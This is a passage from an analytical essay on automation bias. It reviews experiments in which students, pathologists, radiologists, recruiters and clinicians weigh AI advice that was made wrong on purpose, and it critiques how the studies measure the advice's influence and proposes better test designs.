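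The people who surrendered most to the AI in Shaw and Nave's experiments trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence and had less need for cognition, which is the enjoyment of effortful thinking. In the conversation experiments, people with more need for cognition also resisted the AI more, but people who rated themselves as more expert in the subject did not. This makes it doubtful that knowing some physics protects people from a fluent wrong argument about physics if they don't feel like checking it.

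### Noticing one's own susceptibility

People can't accurately correct for advice if they can't tell how much it has influenced them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, compared how much people thought an algorithm had influenced them with how much it actually had. In one experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one whose errors were equally large but went in both directions.

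Participants made their own estimate on each trial and decided how to weight it against the algorithm's before they saw the algorithm's answer, so they could not anchor on that answer. Their own estimates still drifted upwards while they worked with the biased algorithm, from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7. When another 50 people worked only with that algorithm for five blocks of trials, the drift reached about 5 points and grew over time. The algorithm that erred in both directions produced no clear drift.

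Afterwards, participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two had equal influence, because the biased algorithm increased the bias in people's estimates by as much as the accurate one improved their accuracy. Glickman and Sharot conclude that participants were unaware of how strongly the biased algorithm had affected them.

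That conclusion depends on putting two different measures, the gain in bias and the gain in accuracy, on a common scale and comparing them. Participants may also have understood the question differently. They had been setting weights for the algorithms throughout, so someone who gave the accurate one more weight could truthfully say it had influenced them more. The evidence for the drift itself is stronger than the evidence that people were unaware of it.

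The drift also exposes a weakness in the judge-adviser design. The weight on advice formula treats a person's first estimate as independent of the AI. If weeks of working with a system that guesses too high have already raised someone's first estimates, the formula will understate the system's total influence, because it counts only the further movement after they see the advice. Asking people to estimate before they see the advice will not prevent that earlier influence.

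People have some insight into how persuadable they are in general. In the first three conversation experiments, participants rated their own susceptibility to persuasion on a questionnaire. Those who scored one standard deviation higher switched to the model's answer about 4 percentage points more often. This relationship is too weak for the questionnaire to identify who needs protection from bad advice.

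### Students who trusted ChatGPT too little

Several of these experiments paired people with models that were wrong by design. When the advice is good, people often rely on it too little. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) had 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions across 25 subjects. The advice came from a GPT-3.5 model but was labelled as coming from either an AI chatbot or an expert. Students estimated how likely each option was to be correct before and after seeing the advice, and then saw the correct answer. They earned points for accuracy, which could win them cash prizes.

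Zhang measured the weight on advice by how far a student moved from their initial confidence in the model's answer toward certainty, as a share of the full distance. The average weight was 0.37, equivalent to raising the chance that the model's answer was right from 40% to 62%. A constant weight of 0.61 would have given the best scores. Students trusted the model too little even though they had money at stake and saw the correct answer every time.

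Students who thought they were dealing with a chatbot gave its advice about 0.06 more weight when its record suggested that it was 10 percentage points more accurate. But they remained poor judges of individual answers, even after up to 40 rounds of feedback. Answers that they gave less than a 10% chance of being right were right 42% of the time.

As in the jar example, students also lowered their scores by weighting the advice unevenly. They often ignored it completely or gave it too much weight, and would have scored better if they had given it their average weight of 0.37 on every question.

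The experiment took place in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Students who had used chatbots before gave the chatbot's advice more weight, so people who now use them daily may give it closer to the best weight, or too much. In the conversation experiments, participants were ready to follow a newer model from the first question, though its advice could include long arguments and they had no money at stake.

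Zhang also found that students underestimated ChatGPT's accuracy in 10 of the 25 subjects, and tended to do so in areas such as history and government, but overestimated it in elementary mathematics. Advising them to trust ChatGPT more would have helped in most subjects, but not in elementary mathematics.

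## A pathology experiment with AI advice better and worse than the expert's estimate

*Stuck on Suggestions*, published in March 2026, concludes that pathology staff could not fully disregard inaccurate AI estimates of how much of a tissue sample was tumour, even when they "likely recognized" that these were less reliable. Students and online volunteers may follow bad advice because they know little about the question, but pathologists know far more about this task and can check the evidence themselves. If this conclusion is right, the residual pull of bad advice also affects professionals doing routine work. The experiment used a real AI and a realistic task, but it lacked a comparison needed to support this conclusion.

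### Twenty images, seen twice

The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure for genetic tests, which can miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells. Counting every cell takes too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and they often disagree. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists differed by more than 20 percentage points on 51 of 136 slides, and by 60 points on one of them.

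Participants first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with help from an AI that the researchers had trained on breast cancer tissue. The AI detected cells very accurately on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In both rounds, half of the images were shown with a ten-second timer.

In the second round of the experiment reported in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), participants saw the AI's percentage and one example each of a cell it had classified as tumour and a cell it had classified as normal. They could also switch on coloured dots that marked how the AI had classified the cells. An expert who saw dots on the wrong cells had a reason to distrust the percentage. But the dots could also help with counting, so an expert's estimate may have moved towards the AI's because of the dots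 rather than the percentage.

### The reported weights

The researchers calculated the weights by regression.

| Estimates included | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on the AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| All 560 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| AI nearer the truth than the first estimate (297) | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the first estimate (234) | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Without timer (280) | 0.57 | 0.41 |
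| With timer (280) | 0.50 | 0.48 |

A weight of 0.44 means that, for the same first estimate, the model predicts a final estimate 4.4 points higher when the AI's figure is 10 points higher.

*Stuck on Suggestions* interprets the weight of 0.44 as moderate anchoring, but giving the AI about that much weight may have been sensible. The AI was nearer the truth than the participant in 56% of the cases the researchers sorted. With its help, participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the timer and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The claim that experts could not disregard bad advice therefore depends on the weight of 0.30 they gave the AI when its estimate was further from the truth than theirs.

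### Whether the experts recognised the bad advice

After each estimate, the researchers asked participants only how confident they were in their own answer, not how reliable they thought the AI's figure was. They inferred that participants had probably noticed the bad advice, and the lower weight of 0.30 seems to support this.

However, they defined bad advice by comparing the AI's error with the participant's first error, so the same AI figure could be good advice for one expert and bad for another. Suppose 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells and the AI estimates 50%. This counts as good advice for an expert who first said 60%, because the AI missed by 10 points and the expert by 20, but as bad advice for one who first said 45% and missed by only 5. Both experts see the same percentage and the same dots, so nothing on the screen distinguishes the good advice from the bad.

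Following bad advice part of the way can also be right, as in the coin jar example. It may have been right in many of the 234 cases, because an AI and an expert with unrelated errors will often miss on opposite sides of the truth.

The confidence ratings offer some indirect evidence about whether experts dismissed AI figures far from their own. Rosbach and colleagues looked at cases in which the first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five points. Confidence averaged 3.87 on a five-point scale when the AI's figure was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction, and 3.24 when the AI's figure was further away. Experts who dismissed a distant figure as an AI mistake would have had no reason to feel less confident. The lower ratings could mean that they took the disagreement seriously, though the images in that group may also have been harder.

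### What a second look does on its own

In most judge-adviser experiments, people see the advice just after giving their first estimate, and many would repeat that estimate if they ignored the advice. The pathologists looked at each image afresh two weeks later. Their second estimates would have differed from their first even without an AI, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure that difference.

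This matters because a regression can give the AI a positive weight even if it influenced nobody. The AI's figures and both of the expert's estimates tend to be higher for images with more tumour cells. Because the first estimate is an imperfect guide to the true percentage, the AI's figure adds information about it and so helps predict the expert's second estimate, whether or not the expert sees that figure.

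To see how large this effect could be, suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across images, and the expert's and the AI's errors each have a standard deviation of 15. These numbers are assumed, not measured in the experiment, but 15 is realistic. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the disagreements on the lung cancer slides imply an error standard deviation of about 16 for each pathologist.

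Now suppose the experts ignore the AI completely and make new, unrelated errors on their second look. The first estimates and the AI's figures each have a variance of 25² + 15² = 850. Any two of the three values for an image have only the truth in common, so their covariance is 25² = 625. If b is the weight on the first estimate and w is the weight on the AI, the regression solves

850b + 625w = 625

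625b + 850w = 625

Both weights are 625 / 1,475 = 0.42, so experts who ignored the AI would appear to give it almost the same weight as in the experiment (0.44).

The assumption that errors are completely new on each look is extreme. An expert who tends to mistake one kind of inflammatory cell for a tumour cell will probably do so again. If half of the variance of the expert's errors repeats, the two estimates share an extra 112.5 of variance, and the right side of the first equation becomes 737.5. The weight on the first estimate then rises to 0.71 and the weight on the AI falls to 0.21. If the errors repeat completely, the AI's weight falls to zero.

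Research on repeated judgements suggests that people repeat only part of their error when they judge the same thing again. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which the average of two guesses by the same person was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger when the second guess came three weeks later. In *Evaluation of the proliferation marker Ki-67 in gliomas*, two pathologists each estimated twice the share of cells carrying a marker of cell division in 20 brain tumours. One put 13 of the tumours in the same category both times, and the other only 8. Neither result shows how far errors repeat when pathologists estimate tumour-cell percentages, so the AI's measured weight if its advice had no influence could be close to 0.2, close to 0.4 or outside that range.

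If the same features of an image mislead both the AI and the experts, the weight could be even higher. For example, tumour cells are often larger than the cells around them, which may make them seem more numerous than they are. If this affects the AI too, its figures will be even closer to the experts' second estimates.

The reported weights are slight evidence that the AI did influence the experts. They add up to 0.99, as they would if experts averaged the AI's figure with a stable estimate of their own. In the example, where experts ignore the AI, the weights add up to only 0.85 or 0.92, but those sums would be closer to 1 if the example assumed a wider spread of true percentages.

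### How sorting widens the gap

The weights of 0.74 and 0.30 may differ because experts could tell good advice from bad, or because the cases were sorted by the size of the first error, which can produce a similar difference on its own.

Suppose 50% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and an expert having a bad day first says 75%. Almost any reasonable AI estimate, such as 58%, will be closer, so this case counts as good advice. Two weeks later, the expert looks again and says 55%, which is more typical for them but looks like a large move towards the AI. Another expert first says 51%, so the AI's 58% counts as bad advice. On a second look, this expert says 49% and seems to have wisely rejected the advice. Both results could occur even if neither expert paid any attention to the AI.

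In the earlier example, sorting leaves the expert's first estimates typically off by about 19 points in the group where the AI is nearer the truth, and the AI's figures off by about 9. In the other group, these errors are reversed. The regression gives more weight to whichever value is more accurate, because that value also better predicts the result of a second look. The table compares the reported weights on the AI with those in the example, which assumes normally distributed errors.

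| | All estimates | AI nearer the truth | AI further from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in the experiment | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Example: experts ignore the AI, errors are new each time | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Example: experts ignore the AI, half of error variance repeats | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Example: experts always give the AI a weight of 0.3, half of error variance repeats | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

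The exact match at 0.74 is a coincidence, since the spreads are assumptions. But the example shows that experts who ignore the AI can seem to distinguish good advice from bad. In the last row, experts move three tenths of the way from their second-look estimate towards the AI's, whatever the quality of the advice, and the regression still gives a gap of 0.20.

The interpretation of the study therefore depends on how much experts repeat their errors. If errors mostly repeat, sorting explains little of the gap of 0.44, and experts must have responded to the quality of the advice in some way. The weight of 0.30 on bad advice would then mostly reflect the advice's influence. If errors mostly change between looks, sorting explains much of the gap, and there is little reason to think that experts noticed which advice was bad. The researchers' conclusion requires that experts noticed the bad advice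 and followed it anyway.

Even so, the weight of 0.30 is higher than the 0.16 and 0.08 for experts who ignore the AI, which suggests that bad advice had some influence. The paper's 95% confidence interval for this weight, 0.22 to 0.37, is probably too narrow, because the 560 estimates involve only 20 AI figures. The regression accounts for differences between participants but not for features of an image that affect everyone's estimates.

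Rosbach and colleagues face a related problem when they argue that pathologists prefer advice close to their own opinion. They report an AI weight of 0.60 for nearby advice and 0.43 for distant advice. For the nearby group, they kept only cases in which the AI, the first estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. This excludes experts who ended up on the other side of the truth from the AI, which could make the remaining experts seem more inclined to follow it. The nearby group contained only 78 estimates, and the difference between the weights is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

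### A weight that is positive without influence

The researchers also used a normalised weight, which always lies between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, so the measure loses the direction of a change, as *Stuck on Suggestions* acknowledges. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60%, and the expert then revises to 35%. The expert has moved away from the AI's estimate, so the ordinary weight is −0.25. But the normalised weight is 5 / (25 + 5) = 0.17, as if the expert had moved towards the AI's estimate.

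If the expert is equally likely to say 35% or 45% on a second look, the ordinary weight averages zero, but the normalised weight averages 0.21. The normalised weight therefore counts any change in the estimate as reliance on the AI. This is more misleading than clipping negative weights to zero, because a move away from the advice adds to the average instead of counting as zero.

The mean normalised weight in the experiment was 0.51. In the example where experts ignore the AI and make new errors each time, the mean would be exactly 0.5, because the AI and the expert are equally accurate and the second estimate is as likely to be closer to the AI's figure as to the first estimate. If half of the error variance carried over from the first estimate to the second, the mean would still be about 0.44.

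The researchers justify using the normalised weight in further analyses by its similarity to the regression weight. But both weights can be near 0.5 even when experts ignore the advice and simply look again, so their similarity does not show that either one measures the advice's influence.

In one of those further analyses, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. The normalised weight fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. The researchers suggest that experienced pathologists trust their own judgement more. Their estimates may also be more consistent, which would lower the normalised weight even if they gave the AI the same attention as others did. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also had slightly lower normalised weights, and the same explanation could apply.

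### Ten seconds per image

The ten-second timer was meant to imitate the pressure of routine work. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still submit an answer after time ran out. With the timer, the regression weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The normalised weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). The researchers conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring, perhaps because people rely on the AI to save mental effort.

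Experts may have been right to rely more on the AI under time pressure. In the unaided round, the timer increased their average miss from 13.6 to 15.3 points, and people have reason to give an AI more weight when they become less accurate themselves. If the expert's typical error in the example rises by the same proportion, from 15 to about 17 points, the benchmark weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56, which is almost as large as the increase in the experiment. With the AI's help, the timer made little difference to accuracy, with average misses of 11.7 and 12.2 points.

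The weight could also have risen without any change in how experts used the AI. A rushed first estimate is less accurate, so it predicts the second estimate less well. In the example, if half of the original error variance repeats in the second estimate but none of the extra error caused by the timer does, the AI's apparent weight among experts who ignore it rises from 0.21 to 0.28. The timer probably made experts less accurate when they worked alone, but the weights cannot show whether it made them more susceptible to bad advice.

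### Thirty-eight overturned judgements

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, used the same experiment to look for cases where experts abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong AI advice. They counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value, because one DNA sequencing method requires at least that share.

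Across the 560 aided estimates, experts moved to the AI's side of the 25% line in 67 cases. They corrected a mistake in 29 and gave up a correct judgement in the other 38. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports the latter, about 7% of all estimates, as the rate of automation bias.

That percentage does not show how likely experts are to give up a correct judgement when the AI is wrong, because in most of the 560 cases the expert may already have been wrong or the AI may have been right. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line for only two of the 20 images, experts had at most 56 opportunities to overturn a correct judgement and did so in at least 68% of them. If it was wrong on ten images, the rate could be as low as 14%. The figure would be much more informative alongside the total number of opportunities.

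The AI also may not have caused all 38 changes. An expert who correctly puts an image with 28% tumour cells at 27% may say 23% two weeks later without any help. This would count as automation bias if the AI's figure was also below 25%. Some of the 29 corrections could have happened the same way. The pathologists who classified many brain tumours differently the second time show how easily such changes can occur.

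There were 19 overturned judgements with the timer and 19 without it. The average error in these judgements was larger with the timer, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, which the researchers describe as more severe automation bias. With so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily arise by chance.

The participants judged images from public research datasets in an online experiment, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, nevertheless quotes a description of the 7% as "real patients receiving wrong answers". The researchers warn that participants may have been less careful than at work, since they had no clinical information and could not see other views of the tissue.

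### What the experiment supports and what would settle the rest

The improvement in accuracy is good evidence that the AI influenced the experts. If they had ignored it, their second estimates should have been about as accurate as their first, unless practice had helped them. Instead, their average error fell by about a sixth. In the example, giving the AI a constant weight of only about 0.2 would reduce the typical error by that much. Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, found a larger improvement when 69 pathologists repeated a similar task with an AI overlay.

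Participants probably gave some weight to bad advice too, because they couldn't be sure which advice was bad. But the study does not establish how much weight, whether they recognised the advice as bad, or whether any of its influence was unintended.

A reanalysis could narrow down the first of these without new participants, because the researchers published their data. Adding the true percentage to the regression would remove most of the problem with second looks. In the example, the regression would then estimate the AI's weight as zero for experts who ignored it and 0.3 for experts who gave it that weight, whatever share of their errors repeated. With only 20 images, the estimate would be imprecise, and mistakes shared by the AI and the experts could still inflate it.

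A second unaided round would provide a better test. Researchers could have every expert judge all the images alone and then, two weeks later, judge half of them with the AI and half without it, with the halves chosen at random for each expert. Some experts would see the AI's figure for a given image and others would not. If the second estimates of those who saw the figure were closer to it on average, the difference would measure the AI's influence, because both groups would have judged the image twice.

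To find out whether experts can disregard advice they recognise as bad, researchers would need a test that neither this study nor the Olympic forecasting study included. They would show experts a high or a low percentage at random and convince them that it came from an unrelated slide. They would also have to leave out the coloured dots, which could still help with counting. If experts who saw the high percentage gave higher estimates, even though they said they had meant to give it no weight, this would be much stronger evidence of residual influence than the 0.30.

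## Professionals who judge bad advice to be poor and still follow it

Nobody asked the pathologists how reliable they thought each AI figure was. Other researchers have asked professionals to rate each piece of advice as well as act on it, and often report that people rated incorrect advice lower and still followed it. The people who gave the low ratings may not be the ones who followed the advice, so these results may not show that professionals fail to disregard advice they know to be poor.

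### Chest X-rays with plausible wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short patient history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, and described both sources as performing as well as experts in the field. Human experts had actually written all the advice. Each physician got accurate advice on six X-rays and inaccurate advice on two, chosen at random.

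The physicians rated the advice on four seven-point scales: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. They also said whether they agreed with the diagnosis and gave another if they didn't.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of inaccurate advice, compared with accurate advice | about 1.0 lower | about 0.4 lower |
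| Right with accurate advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Right with inaccurate advice | 50% | 38% |
| Accepted both pieces of inaccurate advice | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |

Gaube and colleagues report the figures in the last two rows, and the accuracy with inaccurate advice follows from them. The accuracy with accurate advice is that result plus the gap they report between the two kinds of advice, about 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the others.

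These gaps may overstate the harm of the inaccurate advice, because nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice. Some of the cases tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart. A physician who would have missed the problem alone would also accept advice that missed it. The researchers also designed the inaccurate advice to be hard to spot. It listed findings that supported the wrong diagnosis, and they had consulted six more radiologists to make sure it was plausible.

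Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who accepted both pieces of inaccurate advice as susceptible, but chance alone would produce a group of about this size. If every radiologist had the same chance of accepting wrong advice, about 25% would accept both pieces and about 25% would accept neither. The actual shares are only slightly higher, and none of the measured traits predicted who was susceptible.

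### Who gave the low ratings

The one-point drop in radiologists' ratings from accurate to inaccurate advice could occur even if none of them followed advice they thought was poor. Suppose they rate any advice they accept at 5.5 and any they reject at 3, whether or not it is accurate. They accepted about 90% of the accurate advice, so its average rating would be 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.25. They accepted half of the inaccurate advice, so its average would be 4.25. The same two ratings would give the other physicians a drop of about 0.3, close to the 0.4 in the experiment. Their drop is smaller because they accepted the two kinds of advice at more similar rates.

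The 5.5 and 3 are assumptions, and the physicians who followed inaccurate advice may also have doubted it. Group averages can't show whether they did. Comparing the ratings of physicians who accepted the inaccurate advice with the ratings of those who rejected it would be more informative. The main analysis compares accurate with inaccurate advice instead, but the researchers have published their data, so others could make this comparison.

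The task also gave physicians little opportunity to follow advice they had recognised as wrong, because following it meant answering "yes" when asked whether they agreed with it. As in other yes-or-no tasks, a small remaining influence from the advice could have gone undetected.

Radiologists did rate advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. This is a fairer comparison of opinion and behaviour because the researchers assigned the labels at random, but they suggest the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions. Two of the four rating questions were also about the source in general, and a radiologist can distrust an AI but think it is right about a particular X-ray. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and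 colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up that used only correct advice, in which radiologists rated advice with the two labels almost identically.

### Recruiters who did not notice

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) compared the ratings given by people who followed incorrect advice with those given by people who overruled it. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and human resources employees decided whether applicants met the criteria for a management job. Each participant read 16 two-page résumés, half of them from suitable candidates. A control group received no advice. The others saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was correct for 12 of the résumés.

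| Experiment | Right without advice | Right with correct advice | Right with incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 45 seconds per résumé | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Human resources employees, 45 seconds | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| Students, 60 seconds, some with heatmaps | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Students, no time limit, some with heatmaps | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Students, some with bar charts | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

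On average, participants rated incorrect advice lower than correct advice. But participants who followed the advice rated it about as highly when it was incorrect as when it was correct. The low ratings for incorrect advice came from those who overruled it. Cecil and colleagues conclude that the followers had not realised the advice was wrong. They also suggest that it may have acted as an anchor, but anchoring isn't needed to explain why people follow advice they believe is right.

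Even this comparison could miss a few people who followed advice they thought was poor. In the first experiment, participants without advice got 32% of their decisions wrong, and those with incorrect advice got 42% wrong. There were only two possible answers, so every wrong decision agreed with the incorrect advice. About three quarters of the decisions that "followed" it would probably have been wrong anyway, and the people who made them had no reason to rate the advice poorly. If the people who made the remaining quarter had rated the advice one point lower, the average rating among all followers would have fallen by only a quarter of a point.

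People who followed incorrect advice were less confident in their decisions than people who followed correct advice. This could be a sign of doubt, or the résumés could have been harder to judge. Comparing confidence in right and wrong decisions in the control group, which had no advice, could help separate these explanations.

The table also suggests that correct and incorrect advice had about the same modest influence. Averaged over the five experiments, correct advice reduced the number of wrong answers by about 17%, and incorrect advice reduced the number of right answers by about 15%. Per résumé, incorrect advice lowered accuracy more than correct advice raised it, because participants without advice gave more right answers than wrong ones. The groups with advice were right 67% to 74% of the time. They would have scored 75% by copying the advice every time, though nobody told them how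 accurate it was.

### Whether experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from incorrect advice. They had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were incorrect.

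When the suggestions were correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists chose the right category about equally often (80%, 81% and 82% of the time). When the suggestions were incorrect, the rates were 20%, 25% and 46%. The very experienced radiologists did much better but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. All three groups had good reason to trust the AI after ten correct suggestions.

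As the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI. The most experienced group may therefore have been better at resisting the suggestions, or better at reading mammograms. Correct suggestions would hide a difference in skill, since a novice who copies them scores as well as an expert.

The chest X-ray experiment gives less support to the idea that experience protects people from bad advice. Radiologists were right more often than other physicians with both accurate and inaccurate advice, but their accuracy fell slightly more than the other physicians' when the advice was inaccurate. The human resources employees did no better than students even without advice. They averaged only three years of HR experience, so they may have had little relevant expertise.

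*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. It concludes that experts are better at resisting incorrect advice, but this is based on two studies, one of which is the chest X-ray experiment. Experts may resist incorrect advice partly because they are more sceptical of AI in general, which would also make them less likely to follow good advice. They trusted AI less or found it less helpful in four of the five studies that measured this, and agreed with its recommendations less often in five of ten. Of the 17 studies that compared the benefit of AI help, nine found similar gains for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts.

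How easily professionals can check the advice may matter as much as their experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study from July 2026 in which ten mammogram readers judged 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of these cases that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. When it marked areas in cases without cancer, readers correctly cleared 39% of them, up from 21% alone.

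Readers can look closely at the place a false mark points to and dismiss it, but when the AI misses a cancer they have no mark to check. In eye tracking, readers made slightly fewer and shorter fixations when the AI had missed a cancer. They could hardly have recognised the AI's error if they had not examined the place where it occurred. This is automation bias rather than the lingering influence of advice they knew to be wrong.

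### Explanations of bad advice

Developers often explain an AI's advice to make it easier to check, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested such explanations with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing problems. They saw two descriptions without AI and then six with AI predictions, three of which the researchers had deliberately biased.

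The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased AI predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 when they came with highlighted images. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlights showed that the AI was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Explanations appeared to improve accuracy by 2.3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain, which would have offset more than half of the damage. Explanations therefore did not solve the problem, though they may have reduced it. The accuracy figures also do not show at what point explanations failed. Clinicians may have ignored the highlights, looked at them without seeing what was wrong, or seen it and still followed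 the prediction.

Cecil and colleagues tried two kinds of explanation. Heatmaps shaded the words in a résumé that mattered most to the AI, and bar charts showed how fully the applicant met each criterion. The charts should have exposed some errors immediately, such as the AI calling an applicant unsuitable when every bar is green. Neither kind significantly improved decisions compared with unexplained advice, and unlimited reading time did not make the heatmaps effective. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw the charts were more confident in their decisions than those who had no advice.

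In the 2023 follow-up with correct advice, explaining the advice by marking the relevant area of the X-ray raised the accuracy of physicians who were not radiologists by about 6 percentage points. But an expert may gain little from seeing which part of an image a good AI's advice was based on. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, then to 88.5% with explanations added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

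Jackson and colleagues found similarly mixed results. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In two studies, they usefully lowered clinicians' trust or understanding when the AI was wrong, but in three others they made wrong advice more harmful. An explanation helps people reject bad advice only if they can see that the explanation is bad; otherwise, it gives them another reason to accept the advice.

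### What vignettes leave out

The 2026 review also shows how little research connects what clinicians think of advice with what they do. Incorrect advice lowered their performance in nine of ten studies, but only one study found that it lowered their trust in the AI. Two found that it lowered their confidence in their own decisions, and a third did not. As with the X-ray ratings, a lower average doesn't show whether the people who distrusted the advice also followed it. Looking for such people requires, at a minimum, measuring attitudes, actions and performance together, which only five of the 45 studies did.

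Only two studies took place in real clinics. Most of the others were surveys or laboratory simulations, in which a wrong answer harms nobody. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch says that people who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. But accountability could also make people follow advice they doubt. A physician who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may have to explain why, whereas one who follows it can blame the software. Such a physician would be following the advice deliberately, not being swayed by it unintentionally, though the patient might be no better off.

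Vignettes also leave out consultation between physicians. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually discuss a case with each other after a first look, and can question the advice then. A second physician might catch an error that the first accepted from the AI, but this is less likely if both have seen the AI's answer, since they may then make the same mistake.

Lack of time does not explain all the effect. Participants with unlimited time to read résumés were still about 10 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong. AI support can also make up for lost time, as it seemed to for the pathologists. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which time limits made clinicians working without AI less accurate, but clinicians with AI support did as well under time limits as those without time limits.

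Experiments also use advice that is wrong unusually often, because researchers need enough errors to study. About a quarter of the advice was wrong in the X-ray and résumé experiments, as was 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers a six-reader study with the same 30% error rate. The researchers warn that this rate is far higher than in a deployed system and that their results do not estimate how often AI misleads radiologists in practice. Rarer errors would do less harm overall, but they would also give professionals less reason to check each answer.

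Clinicians may also follow AI less readily at work than in experiments. Jackson and colleagues cite hospital studies in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, so the AI did not change patients' outcomes. Studies of clinicians' attitudes do not show how they act at work. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which used mock alerts and hypothetical cases in acute care, states that its findings concern whether clinicians find such tools acceptable, not how they would use them.

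A simulated ward can recreate some of these conditions without endangering patients. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), physicians assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis by examining a mannequin and reviewing its data. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked them to prescribe the next hour's fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of the AI recommendations as safe or unsafe, so physicians should have been able to recognise most of the unsafe advice.

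Because a dose is a number, researchers could adapt the test suggested for the pathologists. They would set each recommended dose too high or too low at random, and ask physicians whether it was safe before asking them for a prescription. If physicians who had just called a high dose unsafe still prescribed more than those who had called a low dose unsafe, they would be following advice they had judged to be bad.

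## What records of deployed systems show about faulty scores

Unlike simulations, records of deployed systems show real decisions by people who use a system every day. But researchers can't ethically give these people bad advice, so they have to wait until a system fails and its owner admits it.

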